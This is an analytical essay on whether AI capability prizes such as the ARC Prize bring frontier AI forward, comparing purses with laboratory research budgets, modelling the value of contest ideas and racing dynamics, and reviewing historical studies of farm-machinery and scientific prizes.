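# Do Capability Prizes Speed Up Frontier AI?

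## What capability prizes are and what counterfactual acceleration means

A capability prize is a contest that rewards people for making AI systems more capable, regardless of the effect on safety. Sponsors have run such contests for driverless cars, film recommendations, mathematics problems and abstract puzzles. One of the larger current contests is the ARC Prize, which a non-profit foundation built around puzzles that people find easy and AI systems long found hard. ARC Prize 2026 offered $2 million, and one of the organisers' stated goals is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can learn and do roughly the range of things people can.

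The ARC purse is $2 million. OpenAI, a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models), spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). That is over nine thousand times the purse. If spending decides how fast AI advances, the organisers' goal looks hopeless. Yet *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on one of the contest's puzzle sets rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Neither figure shows much about whether the prize speeds up AI. The budget comparison leaves out any effect the prize has beyond the money it provides, and scores may have risen because everyone's models were improving, which could have happened without the prize. Funders who worry that AI is moving too fast would want to know whether a prize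 adds to that speed before they sponsor one.

### Prizes, benchmarks and markets

The sponsor of an inducement prize announces the goal in advance. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a literature review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes two common features of these prizes: the sponsor pays only if somebody reaches the goal, and the sponsor need not decide who should try or how. With a grant, the funder instead picks the recipient first and pays for the effort whether or not it succeeds.

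A clear AI example is the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100% in a series of game-like environments that come without instructions. Nobody won it in 2026, so the purse (the cash a contest offers) was larger than the amount paid out, which was nearly $1 million by Faisal's account. Other ARC money goes to the best entries at a deadline, so somebody wins it even in a poor year. Entrants compete through Kaggle competitions, in which people submit code or predictions to the website Kaggle, which automatically scores them against answers the entrants cannot see.

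Recognition prizes reward completed work. The Fields Medal, for example, goes every four years to two to four mathematicians under 40, for existing work and the promise of more, and each winner gets 15,000 Canadian dollars, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026). That sum is too small to motivate a decade of work on a hard proof. A recognition prize could still affect later research if it makes a topic more attractive, or if young researchers choose problems with the prize in mind.

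A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and it can exist without a prize. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, a year before anyone held a contest on them, according to ARC Prize's history. Laboratories also care about scores that cannot win them a prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's staff were puzzled by the low scores of their model GPT-5.6 Sol and looked into the cause. The scores tripled once the testing software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI could not have entered that model for the prize because ARC Prize rules require entrants to give their code away and cut off internet access during scoring, which excludes any system that runs on a company's own servers.

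This makes the phrase "without the prize" ambiguous. It could mean a world where the benchmark exists but nobody pays for high scores on it, or a world with neither the benchmark nor the prize. The first is the right comparison for judging a donor who adds prize money to an existing benchmark. An organisation that both builds the benchmark and pays the winners, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, may deserve credit or blame for the effects of both. Much of the effect that people attribute to a prize could come from the benchmark.

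AI developers also have a commercial reward for improving capability. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, and customers paid most of that because the models can do useful things. This reward exists without any contest, so a prize has to add to it. Kudymowa and colleagues found a rule of thumb in the policy literature that prizes are most useful where the goal is clear but the path to it is not, and in industries where the market pays too little for innovation. ARC puzzles fit the first condition rather well, but it is hard to argue that the market pays too little for AI capability in general. A defender of the ARC Prize might reply that the market does underpay for the kind of work the contest favours, which is open and runs offline on modest hardware. That seems fair, but it supports the prize as a way to change what people work on, and leaves open whether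 it makes advances arrive sooner.

### A shift in dates

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives than it would have without the prize. In a hypothetical contest, a graduate student wins a prize in June for a system that can learn any unfamiliar board game from its rulebook alone. If someone would otherwise have built the first such system in August, the prize accelerated that capability by two months.

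In symbols, let *t*ᵢ be the date on which team *i* finishes. The capability arrives when the earliest team finishes, at min *t*ᵢ, so

counterfactual acceleration = min *t*ᵢ (without the prize) − min *t*ᵢ (with the prize).

The minimum is taken over every team in the world, whether or not it entered. People who doubt that a prize had any effect tend to say either that the winner would have done it anyway or that the field would have got there anyway. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first is about one team's *t*ᵢ and the second is about the minimum.

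Suppose the student started working on rulebooks only because of the prize money. The prize then caused all of the winning work. But if a laboratory that had never heard of the contest would have finished in June anyway, the prize did not make the capability arrive any sooner.

Suppose instead that rulebooks were the student's thesis topic, and that she would have finished in August without the contest. In April, a hobbyist who had entered for the money posted a trick for reading diagrams on the contest's forum. The student used it and finished in June. If asked, she would truthfully say she would have done the work anyway. But the prize still brought the capability forward by two months, because it attracted the hobbyist, who finished fortieth and won nothing. So even honest interviews with winners cannot show that a prize had no effect on the field.

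Any claim that the field would have reached a result anyway also needs a date, because most things that one group can discover, another would have discovered eventually. A sceptic who says the field would have reached a June result by August anyway concedes that the prize accelerated it by two months.

Overcoming Bias' *The Function of Prizes*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, applies an extreme version of the field-level view to a 1949 result about prime numbers, which it treats as independent discoveries by the mathematicians Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős. Hanson argues that if prizes exist to create incentives for discovery, neither man deserves recognition, contrary to the usual feeling that both do, because without either one the other's proof would have been available and progress would have been nearly the same. One reader objected in the comments that nobody knows in advance how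 many solutions an effort will yield, so a prize small enough to rule out duplicates raises the risk of getting no solution. This is a good objection. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of success by June, the second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%, even though it is redundant in the quarter of cases where both succeed. Duplicates therefore look more wasteful in hindsight than they were. The acceleration from a prize is best thought of as an average over possible outcomes, and a single contest shows only one of them.

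A prize can also delay advances. If the student was two months from another advance when the contest drew her away, that advance now comes later. Displacement is the effort a prize takes from other work. Additionality is the share of the work on the prize's goal that nobody would have done without the prize. Both can be high at once. All the rulebook work might be new, and the same people might otherwise have spent all those hours on something more important.

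A contest can change the direction of research without speeding up AI as a whole. If the contest pulls ten researchers out of speech recognition, rulebook learning might arrive in June instead of August, while an advance in speech recognition slips from July to September. Whether AI overall has sped up depends on which advance matters more for later progress. Anyone who looked only at the contest's own benchmark would see the two-month gain but not the delay in speech recognition.

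A faster result on one task speeds up frontier AI only if the people who build more general systems use the winning method or learn from it. If the laboratories ignore the student's method and their December model learns board games through general improvement, her system's two-month lead ends in December and has no further effect. If adopting her method lets them release that model in November, the prize has brought a more general system forward by a month, which matters much more than an early result on board games. Most of the dispute is about how often prizes speed up general systems in this way.

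Researchers can't observe when a capability would have arrived without the prize, so they have to infer it from similar capabilities that had no prize, from how close rival teams were at the time, or from the trend before the contest began.

### Four channels

A prize could change when a capability is reached by providing money, drawing attention, attracting people or getting methods published. The comparison between $2 million and $19 billion is directly relevant only to the money.

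Entrants together often spend more on time and computing than the purse is worth, since each hopes to win. The ratio of their total spending to the purse is the prize's leverage. Kudymowa and colleagues found figures from 2 to 50 in the literature, which they had not checked, and their best guess for large inducement prizes is 2 to 10. On that guess, a $2 million purse would draw between $4 million and $20 million in spending. Leverage can overstate additionality because it includes spending that would have happened without the prize. If a start-up enters a system it was already building, its whole research budget counts toward leverage even though the prize led to no extra work.

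Attracting attention costs the sponsor much less. A contest draws attention to a problem, including from people who may never enter. ARC Prize reports that all four frontier laboratories, by its count, now print ARC-AGI scores on their model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. Kudymowa and colleagues also conclude, from a thin literature, that prestigious medals seem to motivate people more than cash does, so the size of the purse may be a poor measure of a prize's effect. But attention to a score does not necessarily lead to greater capability. When OpenAI's staff looked into their ARC-AGI-3 result, they changed the software around the model, and the same GPT-5.6 Sol then did better. This is decent evidence that a contest's benchmark can hold a frontier laboratory's attention, but no evidence that any capability arrived sooner.

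Contests draw people into AI research by giving outsiders a way to start, a deadline and a public ranking. Some stay in the field afterwards, and a few may end up at frontier laboratories. The 2022 ARC contest drew 118 teams from 47 countries, according to ARC Prize, whose 2025 results report 1,455 teams. Team counts don't show how many of these people were already AI researchers and how many would otherwise have been doing something unrelated to AI, which is what matters most here.

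A small prize could have a large effect through the methods its entrants publish, because ideas are easy to copy. When people who did not enter a contest use its ideas, this is called spillover. The ARC rules are meant to force spillover. Before they receive their official scores, entrants must release their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Without such a rule, a contest can slow the spread of ideas, since entrants have a strong incentive to hide a good trick from their rivals until the deadline.

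In the first mid-season round of the 2026 contest, ARC Prize gave first place to Tufa Labs for an agent that plays each game by writing and running short programs. The agent runs on Qwen, a free language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the second- and third-place teams used Google's free model Gemma. Tufa Labs reported that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools hurt performance. These contestants relied heavily on large companies' work, but the example doesn't show whether the companies have used anything from contestants in return.

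### Three positions

Some people think capability prizes are too small to matter, because laboratories already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models, employ many of the people best placed to do it, and won't change their plans for a prize that is tiny compared with their budgets. If they are right, capabilities that had a prize should arrive no earlier, relative to trend, than similar capabilities that had none, and frontier models should pass the contest's benchmark using methods that didn't come from the entrants. A large gap between laboratory budgets and prize money is some evidence for this view, but it isn't enough alone because it addresses only one of the four channels.

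Others think that prizes steer research more than they speed it up. Kudymowa and colleagues read the available evidence as suggesting that prizes can shape the path science takes. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) offers a relevant comparison, between the growth of scientific topics after a prize and the growth of matched topics without one. However, it studies recognition prizes, only 45% of which came with money, so it is weak evidence about Kaggle contests with cash prizes. The comparison also can't distinguish steering from an increase in total research, because the prizewinning topic would grow in either case. Telling them apart requires knowing where the newcomers came from. If neighbouring topics shrank by about as much as the prizewinning topic grew, the prize steered research rather than increasing the total.

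The third view, held by the organisers, is that prizes speed up AI by producing ideas and bringing in recruits. The ARC Prize foundation describes its main mission as accelerating progress toward open AGI by making the best solutions free for everyone to use. Evidence for this view would be a method that appeared first in a contest and later in the training of a frontier model, with some reason to think the laboratory was not about to find it independently. Another form of evidence would be people whom a contest brought into AI and who then did frontier work that others were not close to doing. A rising score on the contest's own benchmark is much weaker evidence, since we would expect it under all three views as long as the underlying models keep improving.

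## Prize pools against laboratory budgets

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. More than half of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power.

Computing probably takes most of a frontier laboratory's research budget. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. If that is right, computing made up nearly two-thirds of the company's research spending that year. The estimate is rough because it relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

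Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart that the trade magazine R&D World displays alongside Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). The figure is plausible given the operating expenses of about $17 billion that the company reported for the same six months in its October filing for a public share sale (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). At its first-half pace, Anthropic would spend about $19.5 billion on research and development in 2026, close to OpenAI's total for 2025.

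Anthropic's computing bill differs from its research budget because it includes the cost of answering customers' requests and leaves out researchers' pay. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra, which sells data to investors. These figures give a sense of how fast budgets are growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's computing bill is tripling every year. If research budgets grow at similar rates, a prize purse that stays the same size shrinks by at least two-thirds relative to them every year.

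Other prizes are similar in scale to ARC's $2 million. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, for models that solve competition mathematics, offers $10 million over several years, and Netflix paid a $1 million prize in 2009 for better film recommendations. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends $1 million on research every 27 minutes. Google, Meta and other developers also spend heavily.

### What the money alone could do

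A simple model converts the comparison between prize pools and laboratory budgets into a date. It assumes that the rate of AI progress is proportional to *R*^λ, where *R* is research spending and λ (lambda) measures the returns to that spending. At λ = 1, doubling spending doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate takes four times the spending at λ = 0.5, which could happen if extra researchers repeat each other's work or turn to weaker ideas. The economist Li Gan (2026) assumes λ = 0.5 for computing used in research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

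Now let someone raise *R* by a small fraction δ (delta) for a time *T*. The speed goes up by a factor of (1 + δ)^λ, which is very nearly 1 + λδ when δ is small. By the end of the period, the field has done work that would otherwise have taken *T*(1 + λδ). It is therefore ahead by

time saved ≈ λδ*T*.

For a $2 million purse and a $19.18 billion budget, δ is about 0.01%. Over a year, the purse saves 55 minutes at λ = 1 and 27 minutes at λ = 0.5. The length of the contest doesn't change the time saved, because spreading the same purse over two years halves δ and doubles *T*. At λ = 1, the time saved equals the time the laboratory takes to spend $2 million.

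These figures rise with leverage. At a leverage of 10, the top of Kudymowa and colleagues' best-guess range, the $2 million contest saves about nine hours, and at 50 it saves about two days.

| Purse | Purse alone, λ = 0.5 | Purse alone, λ = 1 | Leverage of 10, λ = 1 | Leverage of 50, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 14 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.6 hours | 23 hours |
| $2 million | 27 minutes | 55 minutes | 9 hours | 1.9 days |
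| $10 million | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days | 9.5 days |

Most corrections to the table make the effect smaller. The leverage columns count every dollar entrants spend as new money for frontier research. If half the spending is new and a tenth of that helps anyone build more general systems, the nine hours shrink to 27 minutes. The table also divides by only one company's budget, and adding Anthropic's research spending at its 2026 pace would halve every entry.

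The formula also assumes that progress runs at a steady pace. When research is speeding up, extra early work saves less time, because the field would have done the same work faster later. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year over an 18-month period. Raising the share of computing that goes to research from 50% to 51% is a 2% increase in research computing. With λ = 0.5, the simple formula gives a saving of 0.18 months for that increase, while Gan's model gives 0.11 months.

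One correction makes the estimated effect larger. Prize money mostly buys people's time, while laboratories spend heavily on computing, and an extra dollar may not be equally productive on each. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If a third of a laboratory's research budget goes on labour, $2 million spent entirely on labour raises labour spending by three times the percentage that it raises the whole budget. The purse then saves about an hour and a half instead of 55 minutes, which is still trivial. The role of computing in the model is also discouraging for contestants, since Tadepalli points out that researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work.

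To bring frontier AI forward by a month at λ = 1, a contest would have to cause about $1.6 billion of extra research as productive as OpenAI's own. That is 800 times the ARC prize pool, so this estimate would have to be far off for prizes to speed up frontier AI much through extra research spending.

A contest might still change how a laboratory spends its own money. If a benchmark led OpenAI to redirect 1% of one month's research budget, that would be about $16 million, or eight times the ARC purse. Total research spending would stay the same, and the formula counts only that total, so it can't show whether the shift would make AI as a whole arrive sooner.

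### What an idea could do

Ideas need a separate calculation, because a method that one person finds can improve every system in the world. Suppose AI developers become *k* times as efficient each year, so that a year from now the same computing power does *k* times as much useful work. If a contest produces a method that multiplies efficiency by *m*, the ordinary trend would have taken a time *t* to deliver the same gain, where *k*^*t* = *m*. Taking logarithms gives

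value of the method in years = ln(*m*) / ln(*k*).

At *k* = 3, a method that makes training 1% more efficient is worth 3.3 days. A 10% gain is worth about a month, and a doubling is worth 7.6 months.

Even small ideas are therefore worth more than the prize money. The 55 minutes that $2 million could buy is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 0.01%. A single 1% improvement that laboratories adopt is worth more than the full two days at a leverage of 50. To dismiss capability prizes because laboratory budgets are so large, a critic would have to explain why contests would not produce such ideas or why laboratories would not use them. The Muon optimizer is at least one candidate for a contest idea that did spread. This training method came out of a speed contest, and developers later used it in large training runs.

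The right value of *k* is uncertain. Three is a round number, and the current value may well be higher. Tadepalli reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI research and development has accelerated over the past year. If one year now brings the efficiency gains that two years used to bring, *k* goes from 3 to 9 and every idea saves half as much time, so a 1% gain saves 1.7 days and a doubling saves 3.8 months. A contest idea of a given size therefore saves less time as the field speeds up, although people who worry about AI risk might care more about each day.

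These values are upper limits, because somebody else would usually have found the method later. Suppose an entrant publishes a method that doubles efficiency, and a laboratory would have discovered it two months later. With *k* = 3, the method is worth 7.6 months of ordinary progress, but no capability arrives more than two months early. Anything developers build after those two months arrives when it would have without the contest, because they would have had the method by then anyway. The longest possible lead is therefore the smaller of the method's value in months and the delay until its rediscovery.

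The value of a large idea therefore depends mainly on how long others would have taken to rediscover it. A doubling that others would have found in a week saves at most a week. The delay matters much less for a 1% gain, because such a gain saves at most 3.3 days and rediscovery would often take longer than that. This is awkward for people who think contests matter a great deal, because the more valuable a method is, the more laboratories stand to gain by looking for it themselves, and the sooner they would probably find it.

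Some of the lead can remain after the laboratory finds the method for itself, if researchers have used the method to make further discoveries in the meantime. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling the computing power available for experiments speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%. If doubling efficiency has the same effect, two months of it would add about 22 days of software progress. This is probably an overestimate, because a method that makes large training runs more efficient may do little for the small experiments on which much research depends.

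The formula also assumes that laboratories will adopt the idea. A trick that speeds up a small model may not work on a large one, and two 10% gains may overlap if both fix the same inefficiency. A better estimate would multiply the value of the idea by the chance that frontier laboratories use it. Suppose one contest in a hundred yields a doubling that laboratories adopt and would not otherwise have found for at least eight months. Such ideas would then bring frontier AI forward by an average of about 2.3 days per contest. This is similar to the most generous estimate for money, but it comes almost entirely from rare successes, so the results of a few contests would be little help in testing it.

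### A market that already pays

As a rule of thumb, prizes suit goals for which the market pays too little, such as a vaccine for a disease of poor countries. The people who need the vaccine have little money, so a company that develops it may never recover its costs, and a prize can supply the missing reward.

Frontier AI is close to the opposite case. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). At that rate, they take in $2 million every ten minutes. Investors expect far more, and press reports put Anthropic's target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Anthropic planned to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion by selling about 801 million new shares at $70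 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). By Mowshowitz's count, it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

A frontier laboratory that hopes to earn tens of billions of dollars from a more capable model has no reason to build it faster for an extra $2 million. A prize therefore probably has almost no effect on work that such laboratories already want to do.

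The argument that the market underpays for open work is stronger for people outside the laboratories. A student who finds a better training method has no product to sell, and if she publishes the method, everyone can use it without paying her. A good public result may get her a lucrative job at a laboratory, but this indirect reward goes mainly to people who want such a job and can move for it.

This defence should worry a funder who wants AI to slow down. If the market underpays for open methods, a prize that corrects this will produce more of them, and frontier laboratories can copy them for free. The stronger the economic case for such a prize, the more likely it is to speed up frontier AI, so the defence works best for sponsors who are happy with that result.

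Arguably, the market also rewards speed too much. A laboratory that hurries keeps the profits if things go well, while others bear most of the damage if an AI system causes a catastrophe. If so, even a prize that only added to the market's reward would make the incentive to hurry worse, though a small prize would have little effect.

### Gan's model of the race

Gan tries to estimate how much of the pace of frontier AI development comes from competition for commercial leadership. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing to use for making AI more capable. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

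At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers, as an illustration, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps some value of its own, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize that Gan sets at half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance, compared with one-third if all three arrive at the same time.

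Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also means spending longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, where cumulative hazard is the monthly risk summed over the whole period. A value of 1% a month means that another month lowers this sum by 0.01. A laboratory slows down only if the value of a month is higher than what the laboratory loses by waiting that month, which Gan calls its hurdle.

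The hurdle is lowest when all three laboratories slow down together under a common rule. None loses ground to a rival, so the only cost is that profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each month of delay reduces the present value of those profits by 0.25%.

A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard as all three would together, yet it bears the full cost of its own delay. Its hurdle is therefore three times as high, at 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality, because each laboratory ignores the harm that its speed could do to the others. The laboratory also loses some of its chance at the prize with each month of delay, which adds another 7.5%. In symbols,

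racing hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π ≈ 8.3% a month,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the last term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

Gan then removes each force to see how the race changes. The takeoff length in this table's second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

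| Forces at work | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. When a laboratory ignores two-thirds of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

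These shares depend on how dangerous the race is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger force.

The most doubtful step is how Gan sets κ, the strength of the contest. Nobody has measured it, so Gan assumes that competing laboratories spend half their computing on research and picks the κ that makes this their best choice. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other two terms can't explain. Real laboratories have other reasons to hurry. Better models bring in revenue straight away, and Gan's model leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff. Laboratory leaders may also think the danger is much lower than 75%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the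 assumed research share, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. The same is true if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

Gan also assumes each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so a laboratory can't speed up when it sees a rival catching up. The results are best read as showing that a large commercial prize could produce a very fast race, but they are weak evidence about how much of the actual race such a prize explains.

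The word "prizes" in Gan's title refers to market leadership, which customers and investors pay for and which a company wins by being ahead of its rivals. In a sponsored contest, a sponsor pays for a score or a solution, so none of this is evidence that such contests speed up AI.

The difference in size is also enormous. Suppose the three laboratories are worth $3 trillion together, which makes Gan's prize worth $1.5 trillion. If a sponsor added $2 million to it on the same winner-takes-all terms, the racing hurdle would rise by less than one part in a million.

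In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. A contest with an open-code rule would not have this effect, because it makes entrants publish while the laboratories keep their own research private. The laboratories can still race each other, and they can use some of the entrants' ideas for free.

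In Gan's model, a contest could have a larger effect by adding a competitor. With four laboratories instead of three, each has one more rival to beat and takes a smaller share of the hazard into account, so all of them put as much computing into research as the model allows. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. A prize that launched a new frontier laboratory would therefore bring advanced AI forward by more than three months, compared with less than an hour for the prize money alone. But Gan gives the fourth laboratory as much computing power as each of the others, and a team that wins $2 million would still need thousands of times that amount from investors.

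## Statistical studies of prizes outside AI

Economists and sociologists have studied what followed thousands of prizes for farm machines, industrial processes and scientific discoveries. Their studies record how people responded to prizes, which a comparison of budgets cannot show. Few of the studies have a credible comparison group of similar people or topics without a prize, which would indicate what would probably have happened anyway. When Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2022, they found only one study that tried to establish the effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself.

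The evidence has not grown much since. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) describes research on the causal impact and additionality of prizes as "still emerging". Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes and would benefit from better evidence that they work, so its admission is fairly credible.

### Prizes for farm machinery

The one study of inducement prizes, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), uses the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held contests for farm machinery at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards.

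The Society published its list of cash prizes and medals a year before each show. Its engineers tested the entries, sometimes by harvesting a crop on a working farm, and the judges withheld a prize if no machine was good enough. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal offered for a machine that binds cut corn into sheaves, and an improved model from the American firm McCormick won it a year later.

Brunt and colleagues sorted British patents into ten technology categories and asked whether a category had more patents in years when the Society offered more prizes for it. They separately counted patents whose owners paid a £50 renewal fee within three years, because few people would pay that to keep a worthless patent.

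Such a comparison is hard to interpret because the Society might have offered prizes for reaping machines, for example, when they were already improving fast and popular, in which case patents would have risen anyway. From 1856 to 1872, however, the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation, which it adopted because it had more entries than it could test: machines for tillage and drainage one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed the year after. Ploughs therefore had their turn whether or not they were in fashion, and invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance. If plough patents rose in the years when ploughs were eligible for prizes, the prizes were probably the reason.

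The table gives the study's estimates for the rotation years. "Not significant" means that the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Change in prizes | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +12% | under +1% | +1% (not significant) |
| One more medal of any kind | 0% (not significant) | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |
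| One more gold medal, with prize money held fixed | +11% (not significant) | +12% | +15% (not significant) |

Brunt and colleagues found a significant effect on patents only in the rotation years, not over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880. This is odd because the rotation removed the influence of fashion, which should have made the effect smaller if fashion had been inflating the results. They suggest that the rotation strengthened the effect by giving inventors more time to prepare.

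It also gave inventors a reason to delay patenting. Someone who finished a new plough a year early could hold back the patent until the next plough year, when a medal would help sell the machine. Patents would then bunch together in plough years even if the total did not rise. Brunt and colleagues accept that this may have happened, and that contests could have led inventors to patent machines they would have built anyway, because rivals would see those machines at the show.

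Brunt and colleagues checked whether the prizes redirected effort from one category to another. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category at some point. These people were not detectably more likely to change category when a prize was on offer. Among inventors who never entered a contest, one additional gold medal was also associated with 36% more renewed patents. Brunt and colleagues take this as a sign that inventors learned from the prizes where improvements were wanted.

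These tests make it less likely that plough makers simply switched to reapers. But they can't detect an engineer who gave up designing looms to design ploughs, because they follow people only within the categories the study covers. The study is good evidence that prizes affected when people patented farm machines, but weaker evidence that prizes increased the number of inventions.

### Cash against prestige

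The farm prizes are also one of the main sources for the idea that prestige motivates people more than cash. The average cash prize was about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even the winners lost money, though winning was still valuable advertising. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes in a category raised entries by about a quarter, while raising the prizes' average value slightly lowered entries, so a small prize apparently gave inventors most of what they wanted.

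The evidence for medals is less clear than it looks from the headline figures. The Society often offered a gold medal and a large cash prize in the same category, so the 144% rise in entries reflects both. With prize money held fixed, the rise is only 11% and statistically uncertain. The estimated effect of gold medals on patents is more robust, but it depends on very few medals, since the Society announced only 16 in the whole century.

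Other evidence is mixed. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies and found that cash spurred innovation in some, while medals did better in others. They concluded that the size of a cash prize is only weakly related to how much innovation follows. They also cite a McKinsey analysis, which found that prizes with more money received only slightly more attention online. Halving a well-known prize might therefore reduce its effect by much less than half.

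### Inventors who preferred patents

Prizes look much less useful in Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017), a study of the Royal Society of Arts in London. The society published yearly lists of inventions it wanted and offered cash or medals for them. Khan matched a sample of about 2,500 awards from 1754 to 1850 with patent records.

Unlike the agricultural society, the Royal Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent. An inventor with something valuable therefore had to choose between a prize and a patent. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, turned down 20 guineas for his improved window shutters and patented them. The society blacklisted Adam Scott after he won 30 guineas for a plough on condition that it would sell for two and a half guineas, then sold it for four times that price under a patent in another person's name.

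Khan argues that this rule led to adverse selection: inventors patented the best inventions, and the prizes went to what was left. Only 14.8% of the awards were for patentable inventions. Medals also tended to go to fields with fewer patents by 1890, the opposite of what one would expect if the society had been rewarding important areas of technology.

The society's poor choice of subjects could explain some of this. Its members included many landowners, and between 1754 and 1782 more than half of its prize money went to a category that was largely fine art. In 1795 it offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over spinning. Such choices would have left few important inventions among its winners even if no inventor had avoided the society. Khan also has no comparison group of similar fields without prizes, so the study can't show how much invention the prizes caused.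 The stories of Morris and Scott are better evidence than the correlation with later patents that some inventors preferred patents.

The two studies are compatible, because farm inventors could win a medal and hold a patent on the same machine. The medal made the patent more valuable by advertising the product. When a prize instead requires winners to give up their commercial rights, inventors with the most valuable inventions will tend to turn down small prizes and keep those rights.

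### Prizewinning topics and their neighbours

Studies of scientific prizes have larger samples, but they mostly concern recognition prizes. Several use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group affected by a prize and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The result is the effect of the prize if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

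*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi, applied this method to 11,539 topics linked to 405 prizes. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers.

Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were on average producing 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and attracting 37% more newcomers. The gap began to open the year after the prize. About 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matched topics, compared with the half expected by chance. A cash award was associated with citation growth only 1.9% higher.

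Jin and colleagues also found that 46% of the newcomers were new scientists publishing their first work. The others had already published on something else, so at least part of their effort probably came from other topics. The new scientists had no earlier topic to leave, but most would presumably have started their careers on a different one without the prize. These figures fit fairly well with prizes steering researchers between topics, although they don't rule out some increase in total research.

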